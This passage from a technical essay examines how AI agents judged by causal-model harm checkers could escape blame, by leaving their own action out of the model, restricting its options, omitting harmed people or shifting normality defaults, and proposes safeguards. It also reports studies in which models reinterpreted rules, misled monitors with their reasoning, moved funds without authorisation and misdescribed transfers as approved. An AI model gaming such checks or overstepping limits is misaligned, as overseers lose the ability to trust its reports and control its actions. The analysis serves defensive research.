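If an agent's causal model treats its own action as a background condition, a checker that looks for that action among the causes of a blackout would find only the storm and allow the action. A better checker would stop with an error because the proposed action matches no variable in the model, and this safeguard is very easy to add. The harm definitions of Beckers and colleagues and of Richens and colleagues need the action as an input, so they give no answer without it, which is safer than returning a harm of zero. Leaving the action out is more dangerous when the question is open, such as "what caused this?", and the agent writes the incident report.

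A small modelling change can turn an agent's action into a background condition. In his forest fire example, Halpern takes as given "whatever factors make the arsonist drop the match". This is harmless as long as the match has its own variable, which can be set to 0 whatever the arsonist's motives were. If the modeller merges the match into the motives, lightning becomes the only possible cause in the model, even when the arsonist helped to start the fire.

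Halpern has also used the step on purpose. In an example from his paper on appropriate models, a Republican wins an election in which Jack, a firm Republican, and Jill, a firm Democrat, both stayed at home. In the simplest model, both abstentions are causes of the win, because either of them could have changed the result of a closer race by voting Democrat. If the modeller treats their preferences as exogenous, Jack could only have stayed at home or voted Republican, so his abstention is not a cause, but Jill's still is. Halpern calls this solution "somewhat draconian" and asks how firm a preference must be before it becomes exogenous. He prefers to rank the alternatives by how normal they are.

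An agent whose policy is to switch the generator off every night could claim that its action is as settled as Jack's vote. Halpern's account of exogenous variables contains a good reply. When he makes the dryness of the wood exogenous, he describes its value as given and out of the modeller's control. An agent controls its own action, so if it writes the model, it cannot consistently make that action exogenous. But this argument depends on what "exogenous" means, and nothing in the mathematics enforces that meaning.

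### Why experiments on the rest of the model find nothing wrong

Since i was 1 that night, the agent can simplify its second equation to P = S, which means the ward goes dark when the mains fail. An engineer could test the predictions of both models.

| Generator | Mains | Ward in the full model | Ward if P = S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Cut | Dark | Dark |
| Off | Working | Lit | Lit |
| On | Cut | Lit | Dark |
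| On | Working | Lit | Lit |

With the generator off, the two models make the same predictions whether or not somebody cuts the mains. They also make the same predictions if somebody brings in a battery, which lights the ward without affecting the storm. An investigator who changes only the variables in the agent's model will always find that model's predictions correct.

To expose the omission, someone has to turn the generator on while the mains are down. An engineer who tries the switch while the mains are working sees the ward lit whether the generator is on or off, and could conclude that the generator doesn't matter.

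If the agent keeps the equation as P = min(i, S), even that test reveals no false prediction, because the equation correctly predicts that the ward is lit when i = 0. The test then shows only that somebody can change a condition the agent listed as given, which is a reason to make that condition an endogenous variable.

The full model is a conservative extension of the reduced one, so by Halpern's result the two agree on every claim about interventions on S and P. The result is meant to reassure modellers that adding detail to a model won't change what they already know. But it also means that a modeller can delete a variable in this way without leaving any sign of it in how the remaining variables behave.

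The reduced model omits a true verdict but contains no false one, because the storm is a cause of the blackout in both models. Halpern and Hitchcock propose criticising a bad choice of variables by showing that its predictions are "inaccurate, misleading, or incomplete". Here they are only incomplete, which is the hardest of those faults to notice without knowing what is missing. Halpern's theorem that a single cause remains a cause as the model grows doesn't help, because it covers only events already in the model.

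### An action with one possible value

Suppose the rules require A to be endogenous. Halpern's definition of a causal model requires only that each variable have a nonempty set of possible values, so the agent can still specify 1 as A's only possible value.

The claim that switching off the generator caused the blackout can now be stated, but it is false under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Each version needs an alternative value x′ for A, and the only value available is 1, which is its actual value. In the original and updated versions, part (a) would require the ward to be lit when A = 1 and the variables in W have their altered values, while part (b) requires it to be dark in the same situation. In the modified version, setting A to 1 and freezing other variables at their actual values reproduces what happened. The action isn't part of a cause either, because the storm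 is a cause by itself and AC3 excludes any larger set that contains it.

The other definitions of harm fail in the same way. Under H2, the action has no better alternative. Under Richens and colleagues' measure and under interventionist harm, the default can only be the action itself, so the comparison shows no loss.

A variable with only one value looks suspicious to anyone who reads the model, but a variable with two values looks normal and can also keep the agent's action from counting as a cause. If the storm arrives at two in the morning, the agent can list "switch off at ten" and "switch off at midnight" as its only options. The ward goes dark either way, so the model does not count the choice as a cause. Every equation in the model is true, and an experiment that tries both options will confirm this. The dispute is then about which other options the agent had, as it was for the car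 whose maker listed only two.

Anyone who knows that a generator can stay on will notice if a model omits that option. Omissions are harder to notice when an agent writes its own code and emails, because nobody can list everything it might have done, and every model of it leaves out some options. A sensible minimum would be to require every action variable to include doing nothing and asking a person first. This doesn't guarantee that the model includes the best alternative, but it stops the agent from presenting the harm as unavoidable when asking would have prevented it.

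### Leaving out the harmful route

The agent can also keep both values of A but leave out the action's effect on the ward. It writes P = S and lets A affect only the fuel that the hospital saves. In this model, leaving the generator on would change the fuel bill but the ward would still be dark, so the action is not a cause of the darkness. The model wrongly predicts that the ward is dark when the mains are down and the generator is on. The experiment that exposes an exogenous A therefore exposes this model too.

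The graphical test for incentives has the same weakness. If the recommender draws its own diagram and omits the arrow from posts to the user's opinions, the test finds no incentive to change those opinions. It doesn't catch the omission because Everitt and colleagues assume that the arrows reflect the causal structure of the environment.

A more thorough omission is to leave the ward out of the model. The model then has variables for the generator, the storm and the fuel, and all its equations are true. But under the Halpern–Pearl definitions only endogenous variables can be caused, so a blackout in the ward cannot be attributed to anyone in a model with no variable for the ward. Turning the generator on and off, in any weather, confirms every prediction about the fuel. Experiments on the listed variables, including the agent's own action, therefore never reveal the omission. Somebody has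 to look at the ward to find it, though a person who reads the model and knows that the building has patients would notice at once.

### Adding the operator's instruction

An agent could try to excuse itself by adding a variable to the model instead of removing something. Let I = 1 if an operator instructs the agent to switch the generator off, and suppose the agent always obeys, so that A = I and P = min(A, S). On the night in question, I, A, S and P are all 1.

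Setting I to 0 gives A = 0 and P = 0, so the instruction is a but-for cause of the blackout. Setting A to 0 overrides the equation A = I and gives P = 0 even though the instruction is still in place. The agent's action is therefore still a but-for cause, and so a cause under all three versions, even with the operator added as a further cause.

The other causes don't reduce the agent's responsibility either. Halpern and Hana Chockler's *degree of responsibility* equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each of her voters has a degree of 1/6. A but-for cause needs no other changes, so its degree is 1. The operator, the agent and the storm are all but-for causes, so each has a degree of 1. The degrees don't have to add up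 to 1.

The excuse works only if the agent also uses one of the omissions described above. It can drop A as an intermediate step and write P = min(I, S), which leaves the operator and the storm as the causes. Or it can claim that A had only one possible value once the instruction had come. Whether orders should reduce the agent's *blame* is a separate and reasonable question, but the agent has to argue it openly instead of settling it by its choice of variables.

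### What each safeguard stops

The most direct safeguard is to require every decision of the agent to be an endogenous variable. Causal influence diagrams already do this, since their definition makes decisions a marked class of endogenous variables. An agent that has to submit such a diagram cannot hide its action in the context, but it can still give the decision a poor set of options, omit an arrow or leave out the ward.

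The rule also leaves open how to treat an agent that makes several decisions. Suppose that opening either of two circuit breakers disconnects the generator from the ward, and the agent opens one at nine and the other at ten. Given the ten o'clock decision, the nine o'clock decision makes no difference to the blackout, and vice versa. Each decision therefore fails the but-for test, and under the modified definition each is only part of a cause. The case of the two companies polluting a river has the same structure, except that here one agent makes both decisions. Everitt and colleagues analyse one decision at a time, and mention that others have reduced longer problems to this form by assuming a policy for the later decisions. A checker should either compare what the agent did with a history in which it opened neither breaker, or use a constraint that covers parts of causes.

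A stronger safeguard is to have the checker supply the causal model, so that the agent proposes actions but writes no equations. Halpern's *degree of blame* gives a reason for this, because it is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given its own beliefs. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An agent that switches off the generator when it expects a 5% chance of a storm has a degree of blame of 0.05 for a blackout. If the agent's own model leaves out the ward, its degree of blame is 0.

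An agent judged by its own beliefs therefore gains by not modelling the people it might harm. Halpern notes that legal arguments may depend on what a doctor should have known about a drug instead of what he did know. A checker can apply the same standard to the agent by using its own model of what a competent operator would know.

The checker still has to match each proposed act to one of its variables, and that may depend on the agent's description. For example, an agent might switch off the generator and report that it is "balancing the electrical load." In a building with sensors, the checker can avoid this problem by reading the state of the breakers, but no comparable sensors exist for most of what an agent does on the open internet. The model also covers only the acts that its designers thought of.

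Where several models are plausible, the checker could take the more cautious of the two rules that Gallow mentions and forbid whatever any of them counts as harm:

forbid a if, for some model M in the admissible set, Pr{ a causes harm in M } > C

An agent gains nothing by adding a lenient model to this set, because the strictest model determines the result. But the rule can forbid too much. Suppose switching the generator off risks a blackout in one admissible model, while in another its exhaust leaks into the ward, so leaving it on risks poisoning the patients. If both risks exceed the threshold, the checker forbids both options and has to fall back on the one with the smaller risk.

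Somebody also has to set strict limits on which models are admissible. If the admissible set includes every conservative extension, Halpern's construction for unrelated events yields a model in which, under the updated definition, an agent that waters the plants during a blackout is a cause of the blackout, and the rule would then forbid watering the plants.

The best remedy for false equations is for people outside the agent to test them by intervention. This doesn't require the agent's cooperation, since engineers can turn the generator on and off during a drill and watch the ward. But the generator matters only when the mains are down, so the engineers must test combinations of changes, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. They also have to guess what to measure. They cannot try a dangerous combination on a ward full of patients, or run a drill in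 the seconds before an unfamiliar action. Testing therefore suits actions that an agent repeats, such as switching a generator, much better than actions it takes once.

### Taking causes from a log of actions

Another safeguard is to take the candidate causes from a recorded sequence of actions, so that nobody has to list them. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) do this in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, using the *situation calculus*, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. They define the *primary cause* of an effect as the action that made it true, provided that no later action in the record undid the effect.

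In their example, a nuclear plant's log lists six events in order: a radiation measurement, a cooling system failure, a repair, a second measurement, a second failure, and a third measurement. The second failure is the primary cause of the cooling system being out at the end. Earlier actions count as indirect causes if they made the primary cause possible or effective. The repair is an indirect cause because a system that is already out cannot fail again, and the first failure is one because it made the repair possible.

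In the hospital example, the log might contain "agent switches generator off" and then "storm cuts mains". The agent cannot turn its action into a background condition, because the log includes it. But the primary cause is the storm, which made the ward dark. The agent's action is an indirect cause, since the storm darkens the ward only if the generator is off. A constraint on primary causes alone would therefore not cover the agent's action, while a constraint on all causes would also cover the repair of the cooling system, as a cause of its later failure.

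Khan and colleagues extend the definition to effects that build up continuously. In their example plant, the core heats by 35 degrees a second if only the pipe has ruptured, 55 if only the cooling has failed and 100 if both have happened. They give two definitions of the primary cause for such effects and prove them equivalent. One can be checked with a modified but-for test, which removes the cause and any actions it preempted from the log, then determines whether the effect still follows.

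The log only prevents the agent from leaving out its actions, and the verdict also depends on a theory of how each action changes the world. If the agent writes that theory and omits the generator's effect on the ward, the check again doesn't count its action as a cause. The log must be complete, and the agent must not be able to alter it. The log also has no entry when an agent sees the mains fail and doesn't start the generator.

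### Whether models read rules in their own favour

The derivations above show what an agent could do. Recent experiments bear on whether trained systems tend to do something similar, although they concern rules in ordinary language instead of causal models.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to train the small model Llama 3 8B Instruct to behave in ways that later instructions would forbid. In one of five settings, the model earned reward for complying with harmful requests, drawn from a set of 300. In the other four, it learned to recommend the risky option of a gamble, the safe option, an immediate payment, or a delayed payment. After ten rounds of training, they gave the model a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite behaviour, and asked it to reason about these principles before answering roughly 60 new questions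 in each setting.

In all five settings, the model followed the constitution less as training went on. In its written reasoning, it reinterpreted the principles or played down the harm, and it rarely wrote that it was ignoring the principles. In one case, it wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because the essay would raise awareness of racism by making people angry.

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated by the conclusion), and the ratings rose over training. One of the researchers rated 50 samples from a single setting by hand, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of Gemini's. This is decent support for Gemini's ratings, though it comes from one person and doesn't cover the harmful requests. The prompts for the four settings about gambles and payments may also have encouraged motivated reasoning, since they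 had the model give its preferred answer before working through the principles. When Howe and Carroll removed that step, the ratings still usually rose, but less smoothly.

Their result about monitors matters most for a checker. They asked an untrained copy of the small model to judge whether each answer followed the constitution, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning included. As training went on, the monitor more often caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor, this happened in at most 2 of 60 cases at any stage of training. A checker should therefore reach its verdict from the act before it reads the agent's account of it. It should also not be much weaker than the agent, although companies often prefer small monitors because they are cheap and fast.

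Models can also exploit vague wording without any special training. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models a goal in their instructions, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible, and then an ambiguous user request that conflicted with it. Models selectively misread such requests to appear to comply while still serving the goal. Because the experimenters supplied the goal, the results show that models can use loopholes when they have a reason to, but provide little evidence about which goals they would have otherwise.

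The evidence from more ordinary work is milder. *Instrumental Choices* gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for 1,680 attempts. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

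| Change to the task | Change in the rate of shortcuts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official procedure made impossible | +15.7 |
| Shortcut explicitly allowed | +6.2 |
| Rule against the shortcut made vague | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | 0.0 |

Models thus took more shortcuts under a vague rule, but it is also less clear that those shortcuts broke it. Better evidence comes from what the models read and wrote. In 69 of the 83 cases that an audit confirmed as deliberate steps towards the task, the model had opened the relevant policy, or a document stating the limits, before it acted. Some models then acknowledged the limit but treated a later audit, or the possibility of reversing the action, as sufficient permission. When the official way to cover a budget shortfall was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's account and wrote that the finance department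 would reconcile the transfer afterwards. GPT-5.5, in the same situation, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Another model described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance.

These explanations resemble the manoeuvres with causal models, in that the model presents a limit on its action as something other people will deal with. According to the study, however, its results do not reveal motives, and it found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' wishes. In a follow-up with the Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, with the official procedure blocked, a reminder of the policy also reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 attempts to 4 in 18.

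So there is good evidence that a small model trained against a rule will reinterpret the rule, and that some larger ones occasionally excuse a breach they have read about. It is only a conjecture that an agent would leave its own action out of a causal model, since none of these three studies asked for a causal model. The conjecture is most plausible for an agent whose training rewards it for passing the harm check, because training would then favour causal models that omit the agent's actions, whether or not the agent intended the omission.

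A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether agents write causal models that favour themselves. Researchers would ask one group of agents to write causal models of incidents they had caused, and another group to model the same incidents as outsiders. They would then count how often each group left out the agent's action, gave it too few options or omitted the people harmed. The outsiders provide a baseline, because modellers with nothing to hide also leave things out. Comparing the written models with the beliefs that the agents' behaviour reveals would help distinguish agents that overlooked the people harmed from agents that knew about them. An agent could also leave the model alone and argue for a different default.

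## Who sets the default and what counts as normal

An agent can argue for a different default without changing any equation in the model. Beckers et al. and Richens et al. use defaults to define harm, but some researchers think a definition of causation needs them too. These researchers point to pairs of stories that have the same equations but that most people judge to have different causes.

### The antidote and the flowers

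An assassin plans to poison a victim's coffee but changes his mind. A bodyguard adds an antidote to the coffee. The victim drinks it and survives. Halpern and Hitchcock write A = 1 if the assassin holds back, B = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS = 1 if the victim survives. Either action is enough for survival, so VS = max(A, B). In this case, A and B are both 1.

This example has the same structure as the forest fire with a match and a lightning bolt; only the variable names differ. The updated Halpern–Pearl definition counts the match as a cause of the fire, so it must also count the antidote as a cause of the survival. Under the modified definition, the match and the antidote are each part of a cause. Most people accept the verdict about the match and reject the one about the antidote, but no definition that uses only the equations and the context can treat the two cases differently.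 *Graded Causation and Defaults* calls this the problem of isomorphism.

Its own example is closer to harm. A homeowner is on holiday, the weather is hot and dry, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die. The flowers die only if the weather is hot and dry and the neighbour doesn't water them, just as the ward goes dark only if the storm cuts the mains and the generator is off. The neighbour's inaction is therefore a but-for cause, like the agent's act in the hospital. The philosophers Beebee and Moore hold that the weather caused the death and the neighbour did not, while others blame the neighbour as well. A theory that gives one verdict per set of equations can't match both views.

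### Only alternatives that are normal enough

Halpern and Hitchcock's repair is to rank situations by how normal they are. A perfectly normal situation has rank 0, and stranger ones have higher ranks. A checker may use only altered situations that rank no higher than the actual one.

The match is still a cause of the fire. To show this, the checker needs a situation with no match and no lightning, which is more normal than what happened. For the antidote, it needs a situation in which the coffee contains poison and no antidote.

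| Situation | Halpern and Hitchcock's ranks | Ranks if poisoning is stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Neither poison nor antidote | 0 | 0 |
| Antidote only (what happened) | 1 | 1 |
| Poison only (the situation the checker needs) | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 3 |
| Is the antidote a cause? | Yes | No |

Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that the antidote is not a cause, but their ranks don't give that result, because the two middle rows tie and their rule accepts ties. Their conclusion would follow if poisoning someone ranked as less normal than adding an antidote, which is reasonable. A human reader corrects this slip without noticing it, but a program using their ranks would report that the bodyguard saved the victim.

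The same rule applies to the flowers. If it would be less normal for the neighbour to water them than for the weather to be dry, her inaction is not a cause. If she promised to water them, watering is normal and her inaction is a cause. The two camps can therefore agree on the equations even if they disagree about the ranking of what is normal.

Ranking whole situations also lets what is normal depend on circumstances. According to Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Hall and Hitchcock had earlier assumed that each variable has its own normal setting. That is awkward for a hospital with 100 doctors, in which Billy is doctor 1's patient, nobody treats him, and he stays ill. Any of the 100 could have treated him, so all 100 omissions are but-for causes. Halpern and Hitchcock use these ranks:

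- 0 if Billy is nobody's patient and nobody treats him
- 1 if he is one doctor's patient and that doctor treats him
- 2 if he is one doctor's patient and nobody treats him, which is what happened
- 3 if he is one doctor's patient and a different doctor treats him

Doctor 1's omission is a cause, because the situation in which he treats Billy has rank 1. Doctor 7's omission is not, because the situation in which she treats him has rank 3.

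This result depends on ranking the whole altered situation, in which Billy is still doctor 1's patient. As written, Halpern and Hitchcock's condition requires only that there be some sufficiently normal situation in which the altered variables have their altered values. A program that applied it literally could choose a situation in which Billy is doctor 7's patient and she treats him. That situation has rank 1, so doctor 7 would count as a cause after all.

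Repairing the definitions with a normality ranking creates a problem for a harm constraint. Every but-for cause is a cause under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions until a ranking is added, after which a but-for cause can stop being a cause because somebody considers the alternative abnormal.

### What "normal" means

Halpern and Hitchcock list several kinds of norm and cite experiments in which each one affected people's judgments:

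- Frequency. Kahneman and Tversky told people about a Mr Jones who has an accident. He usually leaves work at 5:30 but sometimes leaves early to run errands. What was usual for him affected which alternatives people considered when they thought about the accident's causes.
- Morality. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people with different moral views about abortion also disagreed about how abnormal it was to take poor care of a fetus. This could lead them to different judgments about what caused a miscarriage.
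- Institutional rules. Knobe and Fraser described a university department that lets administrative assistants take pens from the office but forbids professors to. People were more likely to call a professor's taking a pen a cause than an assistant's, though the two acts were otherwise similar.
- Proper functioning. Hitchcock and Knobe found that ideas about how a part is supposed to work, such as a heart or a spark plug, also affect causal judgments.

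These norms can conflict. Suppose professors ignore the ban and take pens every day, while assistants hardly ever take one, and the office runs out only because a professor and an assistant both took a pen that morning. If normal means frequent, the assistant acted abnormally and is the cause, but if it means permitted, the professor is. Similarly, if hospital staff routinely silence an alarm that the written policy tells them to leave on, an agent that silences it does something common but forbidden, and whether its action counts as the cause of any resulting harm depends on which norm the modeller used.

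*Graded Causation and Defaults* leaves open which norms ought to matter. That is reasonable for a theory of how people talk, but whoever builds a checker has to choose which norms to use. Copying people's judgments wouldn't avoid the choice, since a builder whose checker ranked situations as one side of the abortion debate does would have taken that side.

### How people judge an AI and a human

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants on how people assign causes when one party is an AI system. Each participant read a story in which a human and an AI system contribute to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100, along with blame and foreseeability. The first experiment had 50 participants and the others about 160 each.

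| Who hacks the accounts, and why | Causal rating of the AI | Causal rating of the human |
|---|---|---|
| AI, because the human told it to hack accounts | 62 | 82 |
| AI, because the human told it to make money | 80 | 51 |
| AI, on its own initiative | 78 | 48 |
| Human, because the AI told them to hack accounts | 57 | 83 |
| Human, because the AI told them to make money | 25 | 92 |

The paper's group sizes for the first three rows add up to 162, though only 159 people took part, and its text and table differ by up to about two points on the last two rows. The gaps between the parties are far larger than that.

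In the first and fourth rows, one party orders the hacking and the other does it, with the human and the AI exchanging roles. The equations match, and the hacking is equally forbidden in both. Yet the party that carries out the order gets 62 if it is an AI and 83 if it is a human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as having less freedom to refuse. If a checker's designers copied these judgments, it would be more lenient towards an AI that hacks accounts on instruction than towards a person who does the same, which is a poor principle for a constraint on AI systems.

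The ratings also depend on how the system is divided up in the story. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. When the human had asked only for money, the human's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the human had done the same thing. Adding the system's developer to the story also lowered the human's rating but hardly changed the AI's.

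These experiments don't directly test Halpern and Hitchcock's repair, because they varied how much the AI decided for itself, not which norm it broke. When participants in the first experiment explained their ratings, 18% of the explanations mentioned a broken norm, 20% autonomy, and 26% intention or foreseeability. A ranking based only on norms would leave out much of what people respond to.

### A default action or a default utility

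Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, and Richens and colleagues use a default action. Each group has examples in which the other's default gives the wrong answer.

Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes a medicine to a patient, who then has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor harmed the patient, though by accident. Richens and colleagues mention clinical guidelines as a possible default, but under that default, a doctor who followed the guidelines took the default action, so the harm is zero.

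Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline, and that no action is harmful compared with itself. They would choose no treatment as the default when asking whether the drug harmed the patient, whatever the guidelines required. The choice of default matters a great deal in their earlier example, where the guidelines prescribe treatment 2 and a patient dies of an allergy to it. In their model, half of allergic patients would have recovered untreated and 80% on treatment 1.

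| Default action | Harm to the patient who died on treatment 2 |
|---|---|
| Treatment 2 (the guidelines) | 0 |
| No treatment | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 |

The reply is fair, because the objection shows only that the guidelines were the wrong baseline for that question. But Richens and colleagues infer the right baseline from the wording of a question about harm, and a program that receives a proposed action has no such wording to use.

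They respond with a robbery example. Bob has $1. Alice hacks his credit card and steals K dollars, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him K dollars. Alice's theft was surely harmful, but Bob still has $1. If the default utility is $1, he is not below it, so condition H1 fails and the theft does not count as harm. To count it as a harm of K, the default must be at least 1 + K, so what Bob is entitled to expect would grow with the amount Alice steals. As in the golf-club problem, a default that high also means that anyone who could have given Bob a dollar that day and didn't has harmed him.

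The robbery example supports default actions less than it seems to. If Alice had stolen nothing, Eve would have given nothing and Bob would still have had $1, so the basic formula of Richens and colleagues also gives zero. They get K only by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve, and Beckers and colleagues criticise this freedom to choose which effects to ignore.

Another of their cases is stronger. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and Eve then robs him, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Eve harmed Bob, so his default utility must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as harming him, because he ended up below the default and would have been better off with the clubs. Richens and colleagues set Alice's default action to keeping her clubs, which makes her harm zero. Bob's default utility is the same for everyone who affects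 him, but default actions can differ between agents. They therefore suit a constraint on a particular agent, whose duties differ from a passer-by's.

It can also be hard to choose a default utility. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Veronica pulls the drowning Betty out of a river and breaks Betty's arm. Suppose she could have pulled Betty out unhurt. Veronica harmed Betty if the default is an unbroken arm, but not if the default is drowning. Beckers and colleagues find the second choice quite defensible, and they know of no discussion of how to choose a default utility well.

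### How an agent could shift the default

An agent can change what counts as normal by switching the generator off every night. In the last section, an agent escaped a finding of causation by leaving its action out of the model. Here the model includes the action, every equation is true, and the log correctly shows that the generator is usually off.

Suppose a storm adds 1 to the rank of a situation, and departing from the usual setting of the generator adds 2.

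| Situation | Rank when the generator is usually on | Rank when it is usually off |
|---|---|---|
| Generator off, storm (what happened) | 3 | 1 |
| Generator on, storm | 1 | 3 |
| Generator off, no storm | 2 | 0 |
| Is switching off a cause of the blackout? | Yes | No |
| Is the storm a cause? | Yes | Yes |

The checker needs the second row to show that the agent's act was a cause, and the third to show that the storm was. Once the agent's habit has become the norm, the second row is too abnormal to use, so the storm counts as the only cause. A person would need months to establish such a habit, but a program that runs the generators in a thousand hospitals could make "off" the most frequent setting in one night.

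Halpern and Hitchcock warn that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every situation that could support the claim. This is easy to spot when the actual situation is ranked as the most normal of all, because then nothing counts as a cause of the blackout, not even the storm. It is much harder to spot when the ordering rules out only the agent's act as a cause.

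A default action can be exploited in the same way if it means "what this agent normally does", because the harm formula then gives zero for everything the agent does routinely. In Beckers and colleagues' example, the hospital with the tumour-detecting system wanted much the same baseline.

Such a default can also stop an agent from improving. Suppose an agent has always given treatment 2, and its makers use that as the default. Treatments 1 and 2 each save 80% of patients, but only treatment 2 kills some who would have recovered untreated. Switching to treatment 1 still has an expected harm of 0.16, because 16% of patients would survive on treatment 2 and die on treatment 1, and it does not raise expected survival. An agent with any aversion to harm will therefore keep giving treatment 2. If the default were no treatment, the same agent would choose treatment 1.

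Default utilities can also drift. If the default is what patients have come to expect, each blackout lowers it a little, and in a ward that has a blackout every night, the next one counts as harming nobody. The default tip in a restaurant similarly depends on a country's customs, but no single diner can change those.

The remedy, which Farquhar and colleagues apply to delicate states, is to compute the baseline from something the agent's actions cannot affect. For frequencies, that means counting only what others do, or what happened before the agent was deployed. A frozen baseline eventually goes out of date, and it preserves whatever bad habits the hospital had at the time. But a person can review it once a year, whereas nobody has a reason to review a baseline that follows the agent's own conduct.

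### Defaults set by law

A norm set by a legislature is harder for an agent to shift. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that the law can supply part of a normality ordering:

- If a seat belt is weaker than the legal standard and a passenger dies, the belt can be a cause of the death. If it met the standard but broke under extreme forces, the law blames the circumstances of the accident.
- In contract law, the terms of the contract set the norm.
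- In much of tort law, the norm is what a reasonable person would have done. A pedestrian who jumps out of the way of a car and knocks someone over is not liable, because a reasonable person would have jumped too.

These norms suit a checker because they are public and somebody other than the agent wrote them before the event. The seat belt example also shows a drawback. If a slightly stronger belt would have saved the passenger, the choice of belt was a but-for cause of the death, yet it no longer counts as a cause if the belt met the legal standard. Using a legal minimum as the default means treating any harm that occurs despite compliance as bad luck, as in the doctor's case. The law also doesn't cover most of what an agent does in a day, and it differs between places.

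An outside body could fill some of the gaps, but it would struggle to write a normality ordering, because a model with just ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 situations to rank. General rules such as "doctors don't treat other doctors' patients" reduce the work, though somebody still has to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict. Naming one default action for each kind of decision, such as leaving the generator on or asking a nurse, is much easier. The reasonable-person standard is more flexible than a normality ordering or a default action, but a program can't apply it without somebody's judgment of what is reasonable.

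### Doing without defaults

Some philosophers do not accept that causation needs a ranking. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, criticises the arguments for adding one, and Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer hold that causation needs no defaults. One defence of this view is that the models in the problem cases leave too much out.

This works for the antidote. Suppose we add a variable N, which is 1 if the antidote neutralises some poison. There was no poison, so N = 0. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or if N = 1, so VS = max(A, N). N = 1 only if there is both poison and antidote, so N = min(1 − A, B). Under the modified definition, the assassin's restraint is now a cause by itself, because if he had added the poison and N had stayed at 0, the victim would have died. Removing the antidote changes nothing, whatever the checker holds fixed, so the antidote is neither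 a cause nor part of one. The updated definition also excludes it, for the same reason it excludes Billy's throw. If we add similar detail to the forest fire, with separate variables for the fire the match starts and the fire the lightning starts, both remain causes or parts of causes, so the two stories looked identical only because the first model was too coarse.

Adding variables to the model will not stop the omissions of the neighbour and the 99 other doctors from counting as causes, though, because they are but-for causes, and a single cause under the modified definition remains one however many variables are added. Without defaults, we have to accept that all 100 doctors caused Billy's illness, and that people single out doctor 1 because he is the one to blame. This sounds odd in conversation, but it is useful in a checker, because nobody can remove an act from the list of causes by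 calling the alternative abnormal.

The norm then has to go somewhere else, and the definition of harm is a natural place. One could keep the contrastive test of Beckers and colleagues, extended to parts of causes, but replace their default utility with a default action for each agent, fixed from outside. The test would use only that action as the alternative. Doctor 7's omission then harms nobody because her default is not to treat Billy, whereas doctor 1's omission is a harm because his default is to treat him. Alice may keep her golf clubs, but her theft from Bob counts as a harm of K, because the test can hold Eve's gift fixed while it removes the theft. The arsonist's act still counts as a harm despite the lightning.

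This combination still gives the wrong verdict on the officer who stays on the riverbank while a sharpshooter shoots the drowning soldier. His default is to attempt a rescue, which succeeds if the test holds fixed that the other sharpshooter didn't fire, so the test counts his staying on the bank as harm. Changing his default to staying on the bank would fix this case, but the test would then also find no harm if he let the soldier drown on a day with no sharpshooters. The combination also doesn't settle who should choose the default for an agent that does thousands of different things a day, most of which no hospital, court or regulator has considered.

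## What data can show about individual harm

Once someone has chosen a default, a checker still has to work out what would have happened under it. Nobody can observe this for a single patient, who either takes a treatment or doesn't. A randomised trial, however large, doesn't reveal how many people a treatment killed, let alone which ones.

### Four kinds of patient

In the earlier example, 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on either of two treatments. Each patient would either live or die without treatment, and either live or die with it, so there are four kinds of patient. Let h be the share of patients a given treatment kills, meaning those who would live without it and die with it. The 50% who survive untreated are these patients plus those who live either way, so 50% − h live either way. The 80% who survive with treatment are those who live either way plus those the treatment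 saves, so it saves 30% + h. The remaining 20% − h die either way.

| Share of all patients | h = 0 | h = 10% | h = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Live only with treatment | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Live only without treatment | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Die either way | 20% | 10% | 0% |

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 20%. All three columns give the same two survival rates, and a trial measures only those rates, because it never records both outcomes for one person. Treatment 1, which harms nobody, matches the column for h = 0. Treatment 2, which kills allergic patients who would have recovered, matches the column for h = 10%.

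Write p₀ for the survival rate without treatment and p₁ for the rate with it. The same reasoning gives

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

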